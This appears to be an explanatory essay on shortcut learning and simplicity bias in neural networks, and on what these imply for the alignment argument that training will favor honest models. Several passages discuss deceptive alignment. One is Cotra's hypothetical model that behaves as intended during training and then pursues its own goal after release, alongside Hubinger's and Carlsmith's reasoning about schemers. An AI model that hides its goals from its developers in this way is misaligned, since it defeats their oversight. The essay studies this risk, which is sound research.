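# Shortcut Learning as Evidence That Simplicity Bias Can Favor Unintended Solutions

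## Shortcuts, simplicity bias and the hope for honest models

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network solves its training task with a rule that its developers did not intend and that stops working when conditions change. A standard example is an image classifier that labels a photograph "cow" because of the grass around the animal. It does well on ordinary pictures of cows but fails on a cow on a beach. Machine-learning researchers study shortcuts because they make systems unreliable in use. Shortcuts also matter for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what their developers intend, because they result from training's tendency to favor simple solutions. A common hope in alignment is that, if honest models are simpler than dishonest ones, this same tendency will tend to produce honest models.

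### Many rules fit the same data

A neural network uses a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, to turn an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a label. The standard training procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), usually starts from random parameters and changes them step by step to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The examples alone do not determine which rule the network learns for turning inputs into outputs, because many rules agree on every example but disagree on other inputs.

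In small cases, one can count the functions that fit the training data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained networks on functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs. If a learner is trained on the right answers for 64 of them, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit the training data, one for each possible pattern of answers to the other 64. A learner that picked one of these functions at random did no better than chance on the unseen combinations.

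So a learner that generalizes must favor some of the rules that fit its training data over others. An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a training process choose one solution over another that fits the data equally well. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). In a neural network, the sources of this bias include the architecture, the measure of error that training reduces and the way SGD moves through the possible parameters.

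Chance also affects which solution a model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) retrained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The retrained versions scored equally well on ordinary test data but diverged on tests under changed conditions. An inductive bias is therefore best understood as a tendency that can be strong or weak.

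Suppose that every training image shows either a blue triangle, labeled A, or a red square, labeled B. A classifier could learn to sort by color or by shape. Both rules correctly label every training image and every new blue triangle or red square, so the classifier's answers on these images can't show which rule it has learned. Testing it on a red triangle would distinguish the rules, because the color rule gives B and the shape rule gives A.

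When color and shape both predict the label in training images, most people would classify new images by shape, but neural networks usually go by color. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra explains a version of this example to a general audience in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), and adds that neither assumption is a logical error, since the training images support both. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment with synthetic images in which color, shape, scale and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested the networks on every combination of the cues. Color was by far the favored cue in all three architectures. Two followed color so closely that their answers matched each of the other cues only a third of the time, which is chance level with three classes. The third, a residual network,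 also picked up some scale, shape and orientation. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who uses the example in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* to ask what motives training produces, says that networks always go by color, which is slightly too strong. When Scimeca and colleagues removed color as a cue, the networks favored scale instead.

Part of the explanation lies in the network before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a simple linear readout could recover an object's color from the upper layers of an untrained network more accurately than its shape. Color was still easier to recover after training on images in which both features predicted the label. But an easy feature does not always dominate a network's internal representations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position,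 and more* (2024), residual networks trained to classify color, texture and shape represented shape most strongly, even though color was the easiest to learn. The color example shows which rule a network adopts when one rule is enough, but not what else the network may have learned.

### Shortcuts and the intended solution

A *feature* is a property of the input, such as color or shape, that a network can detect and use for its output. A network's *reliance* on a feature is how much its output changes when someone breaks the link between that feature and the label, for instance by giving the shapes random colors.

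A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings of interest. Some researchers include ease in the definition. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes spurious features as easy to extract but unreliable. Ease is better left out, because much of the dispute is about whether the unreliable features are also the simple ones. Yet the same paper constructs images with an unreliable feature that is hard to learn, a watermark that a network can exploit only by memorizing a bank of random patterns.

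A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Swapping the colors of the triangles and squares is one example, and moving the cow to the beach is another.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularize the term "shortcut". It defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder test conditions, such as those of the real world. The paper reaches this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible rules, using a toy task in which a network must tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

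- Most rules fail on the training images themselves. "Call it a star if there is a white pixel" is one, since both kinds of image contain white pixels.
- Some rules get the training images right and fail on new images of exactly the same sort. This is overfitting, and memorizing the training images would be an extreme case.
- Several rules also get the new images right. One can sort by location, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by shape.
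- Of these, only the shape rule survives when someone moves and resizes the objects.

The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained had learned to sort the images by location, and it fell to random guessing once location no longer predicted the answer. Sorting by shape was the *intended solution*, the rule, policy or goal that the developers wanted the training data to teach. Geirhos and colleagues concede that what counts as intended depends on the observer. Nothing in the images marks shape as the feature to use. They also note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it is built to respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears. A solution that is easy for one architecture can be hard or impossible for another.

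A developer can detect overfitting by testing the model on held-out data. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023), in *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, point out that no such test can detect shortcuts, because whether a rule is a shortcut depends on all the data the model might ever be given.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish shortcuts that fit the training data better than the intended rule from shortcuts that fit it equally well. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink may have carried information from the doctors' examination that the rest of the picture lacked, in which case the most accurate rule for the training data had to use it. Simplicity bias is not needed to explain that shortcut. Color and shape, however, fit the training data equally well, so the inductive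 bias decides between them. The distinction matters for arguments about honesty because the hope for honest models concerns ties of this kind.

### Why researchers welcomed simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is an inductive bias toward solutions that are simple by some stated measure, and researchers have proposed several measures. For about a decade, they have mainly seen this bias as good news because it might explain why large networks work at all.

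Such networks typically have many more parameters than training examples. Classical learning theory predicts that a model with so much freedom will fit the noise in its data and generalize badly. These networks can fit noise, since they can memorize a set of images with random labels in not much more time than they need to learn the correct labels. It is therefore puzzling that the same networks, when trained on the correct labels, do well on images they have never seen.

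Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied what networks compute before training. They took a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, drew its parameters at random up to ten billion times, and recorded the function it computed each time. They estimated that the most likely functions are about 39 orders of magnitude more probable than the least likely, and all the frequent ones were simple. If SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to how many parameter settings produce them, it will mostly find simple functions among those that fit the data. The regularities people want networks to learn also tend to have structure, so the bias helps networks learn them more often than not.

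Mingard and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind the 2018 paper, acknowledge a gap in that work. Nobody could weaken the bias, so some other property of networks might have been responsible for the good results. They found a type of network in which a wider spread of initial parameters weakens the bias. On simple target functions, the networks with the weaker bias generalized significantly worse. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly. This is much better evidence than a correlation, and it also shows that the benefit of the bias depends on the target function being simple.

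Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the intuition with an example of fitting a very high-order polynomial to some points, using a penalty that rises steeply with the order of each term. If the points lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, even though infinitely many other curves pass through the same points. If the points require a more complicated curve, the fit uses higher-order terms as needed. Wilson recommends allowing every solution while mildly preferring simple ones, which he sees as the common principle behind how large models generalize.

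In the polynomial case there is one pattern to find, and the simplest account of it is the right one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, objected that earlier work had praised simplicity bias based on settings where every predictive feature was simple. Their counterexample is telling white swans from bears. A rule based only on color is simple and gets nearly everything right except polar bears, while a rule based on shape is more complex but could be almost perfect, so a bias toward simplicity favors the worse rule. Dagaev and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that when a problem took evolution millions of years and engineers decades, a very simple solution to it is probably too good to be true.

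### Honest answers, proxy goals and deceptive alignment

Alignment researchers ask the same kind of question about systems that answer questions and pursue goals. Three terms recur.

*Honest answering* means reporting what the model represents as true. An honest answer can still be inaccurate, because the model may represent something false as true.

A *proxy goal* coincides with the intended goal in training but diverges from it elsewhere. In Cotra's hypothetical, developers train a model to design drugs. Early in training, a better understanding of chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model ends up with the goal of understanding chemistry and physics.

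*Deceptive alignment*, also called scheming, is behaving as intended during training in order to achieve some other long-term goal. If Cotra's drug designer realized that further training might remove its interest in physics, it could design drugs exactly as its developers wanted until they released it, and then pursue physics.

A model can give a false answer without being strategic. Hubinger gives the example of a language model that has seen programmers make a certain bug so often that it reproduces the bug, although in some sense it could write the correct code. Hubinger counts this as dishonesty because the output conflicts with information the model has, but the bug serves no further purpose. An answer is strategic when the model gives it for its effects, so a strategic answer can also be true. A deceptively aligned model in training would give true answers whenever they earned approval,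 which is why its behavior there looks the same as an honest model's.

Cotra compares developers to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must use a work trial to choose someone to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help. Others want the child's approval, or want control of the company for their own ends. All of them may do well in the trial, much as the color rule and the shape rule both do well on blue triangles and red squares.

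### The hope as an argument

If behavior in training cannot separate these candidates, the inductive bias has to. Cotra reports that optimists expect a model rewarded for honest answers to questions people can check to stay honest on questions where people are confused or mistaken. They guess that the model that simply answers honestly is the easiest one for SGD to find, as the color rule is. Pessimists guess that the easiest model to find is a schemer, and that a sincerely helpful model is "unnatural" in the way the shape rule is. The optimists' reasoning has three steps:

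1. Training prefers simpler solutions among those that fit the data.
2. The honest or aligned solution is the simplest one that fits.
3. So training will tend to find the honest or aligned solution.

Shortcut learning is some of the clearest evidence for premise (1), since a network that tells triangles from squares by color has learned an easy rule when a harder one fit just as well. But the easy rule was not the intended one, which casts doubt on premise (2), that the intended solution is the simplest. The argument also requires "simple" to mean the same thing in both premises. People who call honesty simple usually mean that it can be described briefly, and showing that SGD favors solutions that are simple in that sense takes further argument.

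## What it means for a solution to be simple

Researchers have used at least six measures of simplicity. Some rank features, some rank the functions a network can compute, and others rank programs or trained networks. Shah and colleagues complained in 2020 that work on simplicity bias had left the notion "vague and only intuitive". The choice of measure matters because it can change which of two rules counts as simpler.

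### Pieces of a decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. Suppose the feature is a single number. If one class has the positive numbers and the other has the negative ones, one cut separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, separating them takes four cuts, so the feature counts as more complex.

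Researchers can compute this measure before training a network, which made it useful for building test datasets. It is hard to apply to photographs, because nobody knows how many pieces it takes to separate cars from trucks. For their image experiments, Shah and colleagues treated handwritten digits as the simple feature and photographs of vehicles as the complex one, by analogy with the bands. A rule that is short to describe can also be complex by this measure. For example, the boundary for "odd numbers are A, even numbers are B" needs a new cut between every two neighboring numbers.

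### The length of the shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed universal computer, p is a program for it and |p| is the program's length in bits. To apply the measure to a rule, one can list the rule's outputs in a fixed order and treat the list as the string. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a short program, but most strings don't. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

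The value of K depends on the programming language, but for any two languages, the values differ by at most a constant that depends on the languages and not on the string. This is because a program written in one language can run in another if it comes with an interpreter. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) compares the constant to the length of a Python interpreter written in C++.

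A constant of that size hardly matters for very long strings, but it can determine which of two short strings counts as simpler. A function of seven yes-or-no inputs, the kind that Mingard and colleagues studied, is a string of 128 bits, and a Python interpreter is vastly longer than that. The guarantee therefore puts no useful limit on how much the simplicity ranking of these functions could change from one language to another. The same problem arises when comparing two goals that a model might have, if the programs for them differ in length by less than the length of an interpreter. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023) that it is unclear when such constants matter to the comparison between scheming models and others.

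Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no procedure finds it for every string, so experiments use a substitute. A common one is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression and is low when a string is mostly repeated pieces. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several other measures on their small networks and found a similar relation between a function's complexity and how often random parameters produced it.

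### Running time

A short program can take a very long time to run, and K does not measure running time. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, without human data. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, so the trained network contains little information as measured by K, even though it is large and plays better than any human.

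Two variants take time into account. One sets a limit and asks for the shortest program that finishes within it, or, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) puts it, for the best compression when decompression must meet a time bound. The other, due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the running time t to the length of the program. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it as follows, with the logarithm rounded up:

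Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : U(p) outputs x in at most t steps }

Levin's measure penalizes slow programs very lightly, because doubling the running time adds only one bit. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) motivates the measure with a very short program that runs for a million years before producing an answer. On a machine that does a billion steps a second, those million years add only about 75 bits.

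Program length and running time can rank the same two rules in opposite orders. Suppose a task assigns a 0 or a 1 to each whole number from 0 to 1,023. A 500-bit program finds a number's label by writing the number at the start of a long string of bits, scrambling the string a trillion times in a fixed way and reading off the last bit. Suppose also that there is no quicker way to do this calculation. A lookup table can give the same labels by storing all 1,024 of them, with another 100 bits of code to find the right entry. At 1,124 bits, the table is longer than the program, but it runs much faster.

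| Measure | Lookup table | Scrambling program | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | 1,124 bits | 500 bits | Program |
| Running time per label | about 16 steps | about a trillion steps | Table |
| Length plus log of running time | 1,128 bits | 540 bits | Program |

A neural network trained on this task would almost certainly end up with something like the table. A standard feedforward network passes each input through a fixed number of layers, so to run the program it would need roughly one layer for each round of scrambling. If the scrambling is good, the examples wouldn't reveal the program either. Finzi and colleagues point out that the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks random to any observer who has realistic computing power and lacks the key. So a solution can have the shortest program and training can still be unable to find it. Running time also matters in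 the debate about deception, because a deceptive model may have to do extra reasoning.

### The number of parameters used

Another measure of simplicity is the number of parameters a network needs to implement a rule. Carlsmith prefers it to program length because it doesn't require choosing a programming language, and because we know parameters are a resource SGD has to work with. Carlsmith leaves open how to count them.

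Scimeca and colleagues found one way to measure simplicity in the experiment where color, scale, shape and orientation all predicted the label equally well. They varied the width of a residual network and looked for the smallest version that could learn to label the images by one cue with a training error below 1%. Color needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, and no network they tried learned it fully. When all four cues were available, their residual network relied on them in the same order.

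The preference also barely changed across ten random initializations. On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well, all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But none of these cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used another cue that nobody had labeled.

Scimeca and colleagues looked at where the different solutions lie in parameter space, the set of all possible settings of a network's parameters. Training on the ambiguous images nearly always produced a network that used color, so to get one that used shape, for example, they trained it on images labeled by shape alone. They then shifted each network's parameters by a random amount and trained it again on the ambiguous images. Networks that started far from a color solution still returned to color, and networks that started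 at some distance from a shape, scale or orientation solution also drifted toward color. In another test, they connected a color network to an orientation network by a path along which every network still classified the ambiguous images correctly. The networks on this path used color, except for those close to the orientation end.

These results suggest that color solutions take up far more of parameter space than the others, which Scimeca and colleagues attribute to color's low complexity. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the preference. It rests on the ranking of four cues, and two rankings of four things match exactly by chance one time in 24. The distance test also ranked shape ahead of scale, while the other two rankings put scale first. Distance measured in a few directions is also only a rough guide to volume in a space with so many dimensions.

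### The share of parameter space

One can also directly measure the share of parameter space that a function occupies. Let P(f) be the probability that a network computes the function f when its parameters are drawn at random from the distribution used to start training. A function with a larger P(f) counts as simpler, and −log₂ P(f) gives its complexity in bits.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated that the probability of randomly drawing parameters that behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model, is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or 1.2 billion bits. They also found that overfitted networks occupied smaller regions of parameter space than networks that generalized well.

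Mingard and colleagues asked how P(f) relates to a measure that makes no reference to networks. They drew 100 million random settings for a ten-layer network with seven yes-or-no inputs, wrote each resulting function as a string of 128 outputs and computed the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, K. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants that do not depend on f. The formula only sets a ceiling. It rules out complex functions that are also common, but it allows a simple function to be rare. So a short description of a solution is not enough to show that random parameters will often produce it.

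The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. With the usual spread of initial parameters, the fall in each function's probability almost exactly cancels this growth, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With the wider spread that weakens the bias, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that random networks were nearly always complex.

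This difference remained after Mingard and colleagues trained each kind of network from 1,000 starting points until it fit its training data. The networks with a strong simplicity bias usually settled on a function simpler than the target function, and those with a weak bias usually settled on a more complex one. The researchers could predict the main pattern from how common each level of complexity was among random networks and how well the best functions at that level fit the data, without using any information about the steps SGD takes. This is good evidence that, in this small system, parameter space largely determined which functions training found.

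The full calculation isn't feasible for larger networks. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), Mingard and colleagues could show only that widening the initial spread made generalization worse. On MNIST, they also confirmed that a wider spread made random networks more complex. They accept that SGD may add other useful biases.

Researchers still disagree about how closely SGD follows the shares of parameter space. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) starts from two conflicting results. In one, researchers drew random parameters until a network fit up to 32 training examples, and these networks generalized worse than networks trained by SGD. In the other, which used more data, typical solutions generalized about as well as SGD's or better. Pakman and colleagues estimated parameter-space volumes for networks with two-valued parameters,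 using 30, 300 and 600 training images. SGD's advantage over random drawing generally shrank as the data grew, so with little data SGD's own bias matters a good deal and P(f) is a poorer guide to what training will find.

### Ease of learning

The last measure asks how much data a network needs before it has learned a rule. *Prequential coding* turns this into a number of bits. Imagine that Alice wants to send Bob the labels for a set of images that both of them have. They also have identical copies of an untrained network and its training procedure. Alice sends the labels one at a time, in a code based on the network's current predictions, and after each label both of them retrain their copies. A label to which the network gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. That is one bit if the network was guessing between two classes, and about 0.15 bits if it gave the right answer 90%. The total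 for N labels is

L = Σ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ), summed from i = 1 to N

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label and pᵢ is the network after training on the first i − 1 examples. Alice never sends any parameters, but at the end Bob can train the same final network, p_N, that she has. Marty and colleagues therefore split the total into two parts:

L = Σ [log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)] + Σ −log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ)

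The second sum is the number of bits that would have been needed to encode the labels if the final network had been available from the start. The first is the extra loss accumulated before the network converged, which Marty and colleagues use to estimate the final network's description length. On a graph of the loss, it is the area between the learning curve and its final level. If a network guesses between two classes for 20 labels and then predicts the rest correctly with near certainty, the estimate is about 20 bits, compared with about 2,000 bits if it guesses for 2,000 labels.

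Retraining after every label takes too much compute, so researchers retrain at intervals. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) reports encoding the MNIST labels this way in about 4,100 bits, roughly 2% of the length needed without a model.

Every bit Alice sends encodes a label, so it isn't obvious that the extra loss measures the network's complexity. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) partly justifies this reading by proving that the extra loss is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters. This length depends on how surprising the parameters would be to someone who knew the images and the training procedure but not the labels. The theorem requires the final network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as one could assign them from knowing its parameters.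 This condition fails for a network that fits its data badly and can fail for one that has memorized its labels, and nobody can check it directly for a realistic network. In experiments with 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the extra loss had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between performance on training data and on new data. These results are a reason to treat the extra loss as a measure of complexity, though strictly it is an upper bound.

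The measure also depends on the learner. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe prequential code length as the information in a dataset "relative to a learning algorithm". *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that bounding the Kolmogorov complexity of the data requires adding the length of the learning algorithm to this code length. Marty and colleagues note that pretraining on other data makes a rule simpler by this measure, since the network has already learned some of the structure the rule needs. A language model that already represents honesty might therefore learn to answer honestly from few examples, while the same rule could be very complex for a network starting from random parameters. How much this complexity matters also depends on the amount of training data.

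### When "simple" means "favored by training"

Carlsmith distinguishes three senses of simplicity in arguments about scheming, two of which are re-writing simplicity and parameter simplicity. *Re-writing simplicity* is measured by the length of the program that would result from rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Hubinger uses this sense, which assumes that the network implements an algorithm someone could state without copying out the network. *Parameter simplicity* is measured by the number of parameters the algorithm uses. Carlsmith finds it plausible that SGD favors parameter simplicity, because an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other things that improve the model's score.

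The third sense, *trivial simplicity*, is just a higher prior probability. Carlsmith's example is a murder in a town of a thousand people who are all equally likely to be guilty. "The murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", so it takes less evidence to establish. Calling the first hypothesis simpler in this sense only restates that it is more probable. Occam's razor, by contrast, is the substantive claim that hypotheses which are simple by some independent standard are more likely to be true.

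If simplicity is trivial, meaning that a solution counts as simple just because training prefers it, the optimists' argument is circular. The premise "training prefers simpler solutions" becomes "training prefers the solutions it prefers", a tautology. The premise "the honest solution is the simplest" becomes "training prefers the honest solution", which is the conclusion the argument was supposed to prove. No experiment on shortcuts could count against the first premise, because whichever feature a network used to sort objects, such as color or shape, would count as simple.

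Expressing the measure in bits does not remove the problem. Any probability distribution has a code that gives likelier items shorter codewords, with lengths of about −log₂ P. A code built from P(f) itself will therefore give short descriptions to whatever functions random networks often compute. Carlsmith suspects that the Levin bound, a theoretical result cited to explain simplicity bias, is empty for this reason, but notes that Mingard considers it non-trivial. Pakman and colleagues similarly object to explaining good generalization by the large volume of solutions that generalize well. They call this "either tautological or ill-defined", since whether a solution generalizes depends on data outside the training set.

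To avoid circularity, a measure of simplicity must be computable without looking at what training chose, and it must be possible for training to favor functions that are complex by that measure. Lempel-Ziv complexity meets both conditions because it depends only on a function's outputs. Mingard and colleagues found that networks initialized with a wide spread of weights mostly computed functions that were complex by this measure, which would be impossible if "simple" just meant whatever networks favor. Carlsmith also finds the Lempel-Ziv results more substantive than the bound. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues (2024) argue that each architecture has a preferred level of complexity, visible in networks with random parameters, and that it generalizes when this level matches the task. On their account, the popular ReLU networks do well because they prefer low complexity and many tasks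 call for it. The preference for simple functions is therefore a contingent fact about particular architectures.

The claim that training finds what is easy to learn is close to a tautology unless ease of learning is measured separately from what training finds. Marty and colleagues measured it separately by training networks on one feature at a time, with the others shuffled. They used these measurements to predict how much data a network with access to all the features would need before it switched from one to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Scimeca and colleagues also kept the two separate, obtaining parameter counts for each cue alone before comparing them with the networks' preferences.

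A similar test for honesty would use questions whose answers the researchers know. They could train one copy of a model to answer honestly and another to follow a particular dishonest rule, and measure how much extra loss each accumulated before it converged. They would then train a third copy on questions where both rules give the same answers, and see which rule it had learned.

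## Experiments in which networks use only the simplest feature

In 2020, Shah and colleagues built datasets in which one simple feature and one or more complex features each predict the label. They checked that networks could learn the complex features when nothing else was available. When both kinds of feature were available, the networks used only the simplest one in almost every setting.

### Data with a known simplest feature

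Most of the datasets consist of lists of 50 numbers, each list with a positive or negative label. Each number is a feature that follows one of three patterns:

- *Linear.* Positive examples have a value between 0.1 and 1, and negative ones have a value between −1 and −0.1.
- *Noisy linear.* This is the same, except that a fraction p of the examples have a value between −0.1 and 0.1 whatever their label. A classifier can only guess on those, so the best possible accuracy is 1 − p/2, or 95% when p is 10%.
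- *Slab.* The classes alternate in k bands, which takes k − 1 cuts.

The main dataset has one linear feature and 49 slab features with five bands each. Another, with one five-band slab and 49 seven-band slabs, tests whether networks prefer the simplest feature even when it isn't linear. Shah and colleagues also rotated the data at random, so that no input coordinate corresponded to a single feature.

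A more realistic test uses images with a handwritten digit from MNIST stacked above a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other always pairs a one with a truck. Either half of the image is enough to tell the classes apart, but the digit is the simpler feature.

### Shuffling a feature to measure reliance

To test whether a trained network relies on a feature, Shah and colleagues randomly shuffled that feature's values across the test examples and left everything else unchanged. An image of the digit one above a truck might now show a zero above the same truck. The feature keeps its usual range of values but is no longer linked to the label.

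If shuffling a feature lowers accuracy to 50%, the network relied entirely on that feature to predict the label, and if accuracy doesn't change, the network wasn't using it. For a network that used both halves of the image, accuracy would fall somewhere in between.

Accuracy alone can miss a network's weak reliance on a feature. Suppose a network adds three points for a one, subtracts three for a zero, adds one for a truck, and subtracts one for a car, then answers "class two" when the total is positive. Its scores on ordinary images are 4 and −4. Shuffling the photographs changes some of these to 2 and −2 but doesn't change any answers. Shah and colleagues therefore compared the scores as well as the answers. They also reported the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank positive examples above negative ones and is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

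| Data | Networks | AUC with the simplest feature shuffled | AUC with all other features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear feature, 49 five-band slabs | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One five-band slab, 49 seven-band slabs | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST digit above CIFAR photograph | MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50, DenseNet121 | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

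Shuffling the complex features also left the distribution of scores essentially unchanged, so the networks did not rely on those features even weakly. The networks were just as confident when the photograph and the digit indicated different classes as when both indicated the same class.

The networks could learn the complex features. With the simple feature removed, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy on the slabs from the same number of examples, and GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the photographs alone. When Shah and colleagues trained a network with 2,000 hidden units on one linear feature and 249 complex slab features, it still used only the linear feature. Shuffling all the slabs did not change the AUC, while shuffling the linear feature lowered it to 0.5.

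The image result is slightly weaker evidence than the others because the two halves of each image were not quite equally predictive. The digits allow 100% accuracy and the photographs about 95%, at least for GoogLeNet, so this difference may explain part of the preference for digits. In the 50-number datasets in the table, every feature predicts the label perfectly.

Shah and colleagues also varied the optimizer, the activation function, dropout, weight decay, the choice of digits and photographs, and the number of features. They multiplied the initial parameters by factors from 0.1 to 10. None of this changed the result, but starting from a network that already used slabs did. They blended the parameters of such a network with random ones and trained the blend on data that also contained a linear feature. When the slab network made up half of the blend or less, the final network used only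 the linear feature. With a larger share, it still relied on the slabs somewhat, though much less than before. Even when training started from the slab network alone, the final network also used the linear feature.

Other researchers have reproduced the image result. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tested a residual network on similar images in which the two halves pointed to different classes. When the digit had predicted the label perfectly in training, the network got 0% of the conflicting images right. However, a network whose output ignores a feature can still represent that feature internally. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the highest-ranked components of networks trained on this task respond to the photographs.

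### When the simple feature is less accurate

The color and shape rules for triangles and squares fit the training data equally well, so a very weak preference could decide between them. Shah and colleagues also tested whether the preference persists when the simple feature is less accurate. They trained fully connected networks of six sizes on 40,000 examples with one noisy linear feature and 49 seven-band slab features. The linear feature allows 95% accuracy, while each slab feature allows 100%.

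The networks got 94% to 95% of new examples right, about the most possible with the noisy feature alone. Shuffling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance. But networks of the same sizes reached about 100% when trained on the slabs alone. Shah and colleagues chose the networks in the main test as the best from 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, each trained for up to ten million updates.

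Accuracy on the training examples was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks had learned the right answers to most of the examples that the noisy feature could not classify. They must have done this largely by memorizing, since accuracy on new examples did not improve. Using any one of the slabs would have corrected the same errors and worked on new examples too.

This result supports a stronger version of the optimists' first premise, that training prefers simpler solutions, because the preference does more than break ties. It also makes their second premise, that the honest solution is the simplest, more important. If honesty is simplest, a strong bias could protect it against some mistakes in the training data. But if a dishonest rule is simplest, the model might keep that rule even after developers add some questions on which it fails, by memorizing those questions as exceptions.

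### Ensembles and adversarial training

An *ensemble* combines the predictions of several separately trained networks, which helps when the networks make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues first tried it on data where every feature was a five-band slab, with so few examples that single networks reached only about 75% accuracy. Different networks used different slabs, depending on their random starting parameters. Combining five networks raised accuracy by about 15%, and combining ten raised it by about 20%.

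Another experiment used data with a very noisy linear feature, which allowed 75% accuracy, and seven-band slabs, which predicted the label perfectly. Every network relied on the linear feature and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks also reached only 75%. Retraining from new random parameters changes which feature a network uses only when the features are about equally simple.

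*Adversarial training* changes each training example slightly, within a set limit, to make the network fail, and then trains the network on the changed example. Shah and colleagues tested it on data with ten simpler features, which were five-band slabs with narrow gaps between the bands, and ten complex ones, which were seven-band slabs with wider gaps. A classifier that used all twenty features could withstand changes up to 0.62, but one that used only the simpler ten could withstand changes only up to 0.30. Networks with 1,000 units per layer learned to withstand changes up to 0.25 by combining several of the simpler slabs. When the limit reached 0.30, where only the complex slabs could have helped, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%. The networks did not learn to use the complex slabs at any setting.

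Adversarial training raised accuracy on maliciously altered versions of the joined images from about zero to between 98% and 99%. Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs, but their table lists accuracy of about 50% under a heading for shuffled photographs, which would mean that the networks relied on them. The heading is probably a mistake for shuffled digits, because the table gives the same figure for ordinarily trained networks, and the paper's other results show that shuffling the photographs does not affect those networks' accuracy.

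### A proof for one small network

Shah and colleagues also proved that training produces this preference in a simplified version of their data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d numbers:

- x₁ = y
- x₂ = 0 if y = −1, and x₂ is +1 or −1 at random if y = +1
- x₃, …, x_d are random noise

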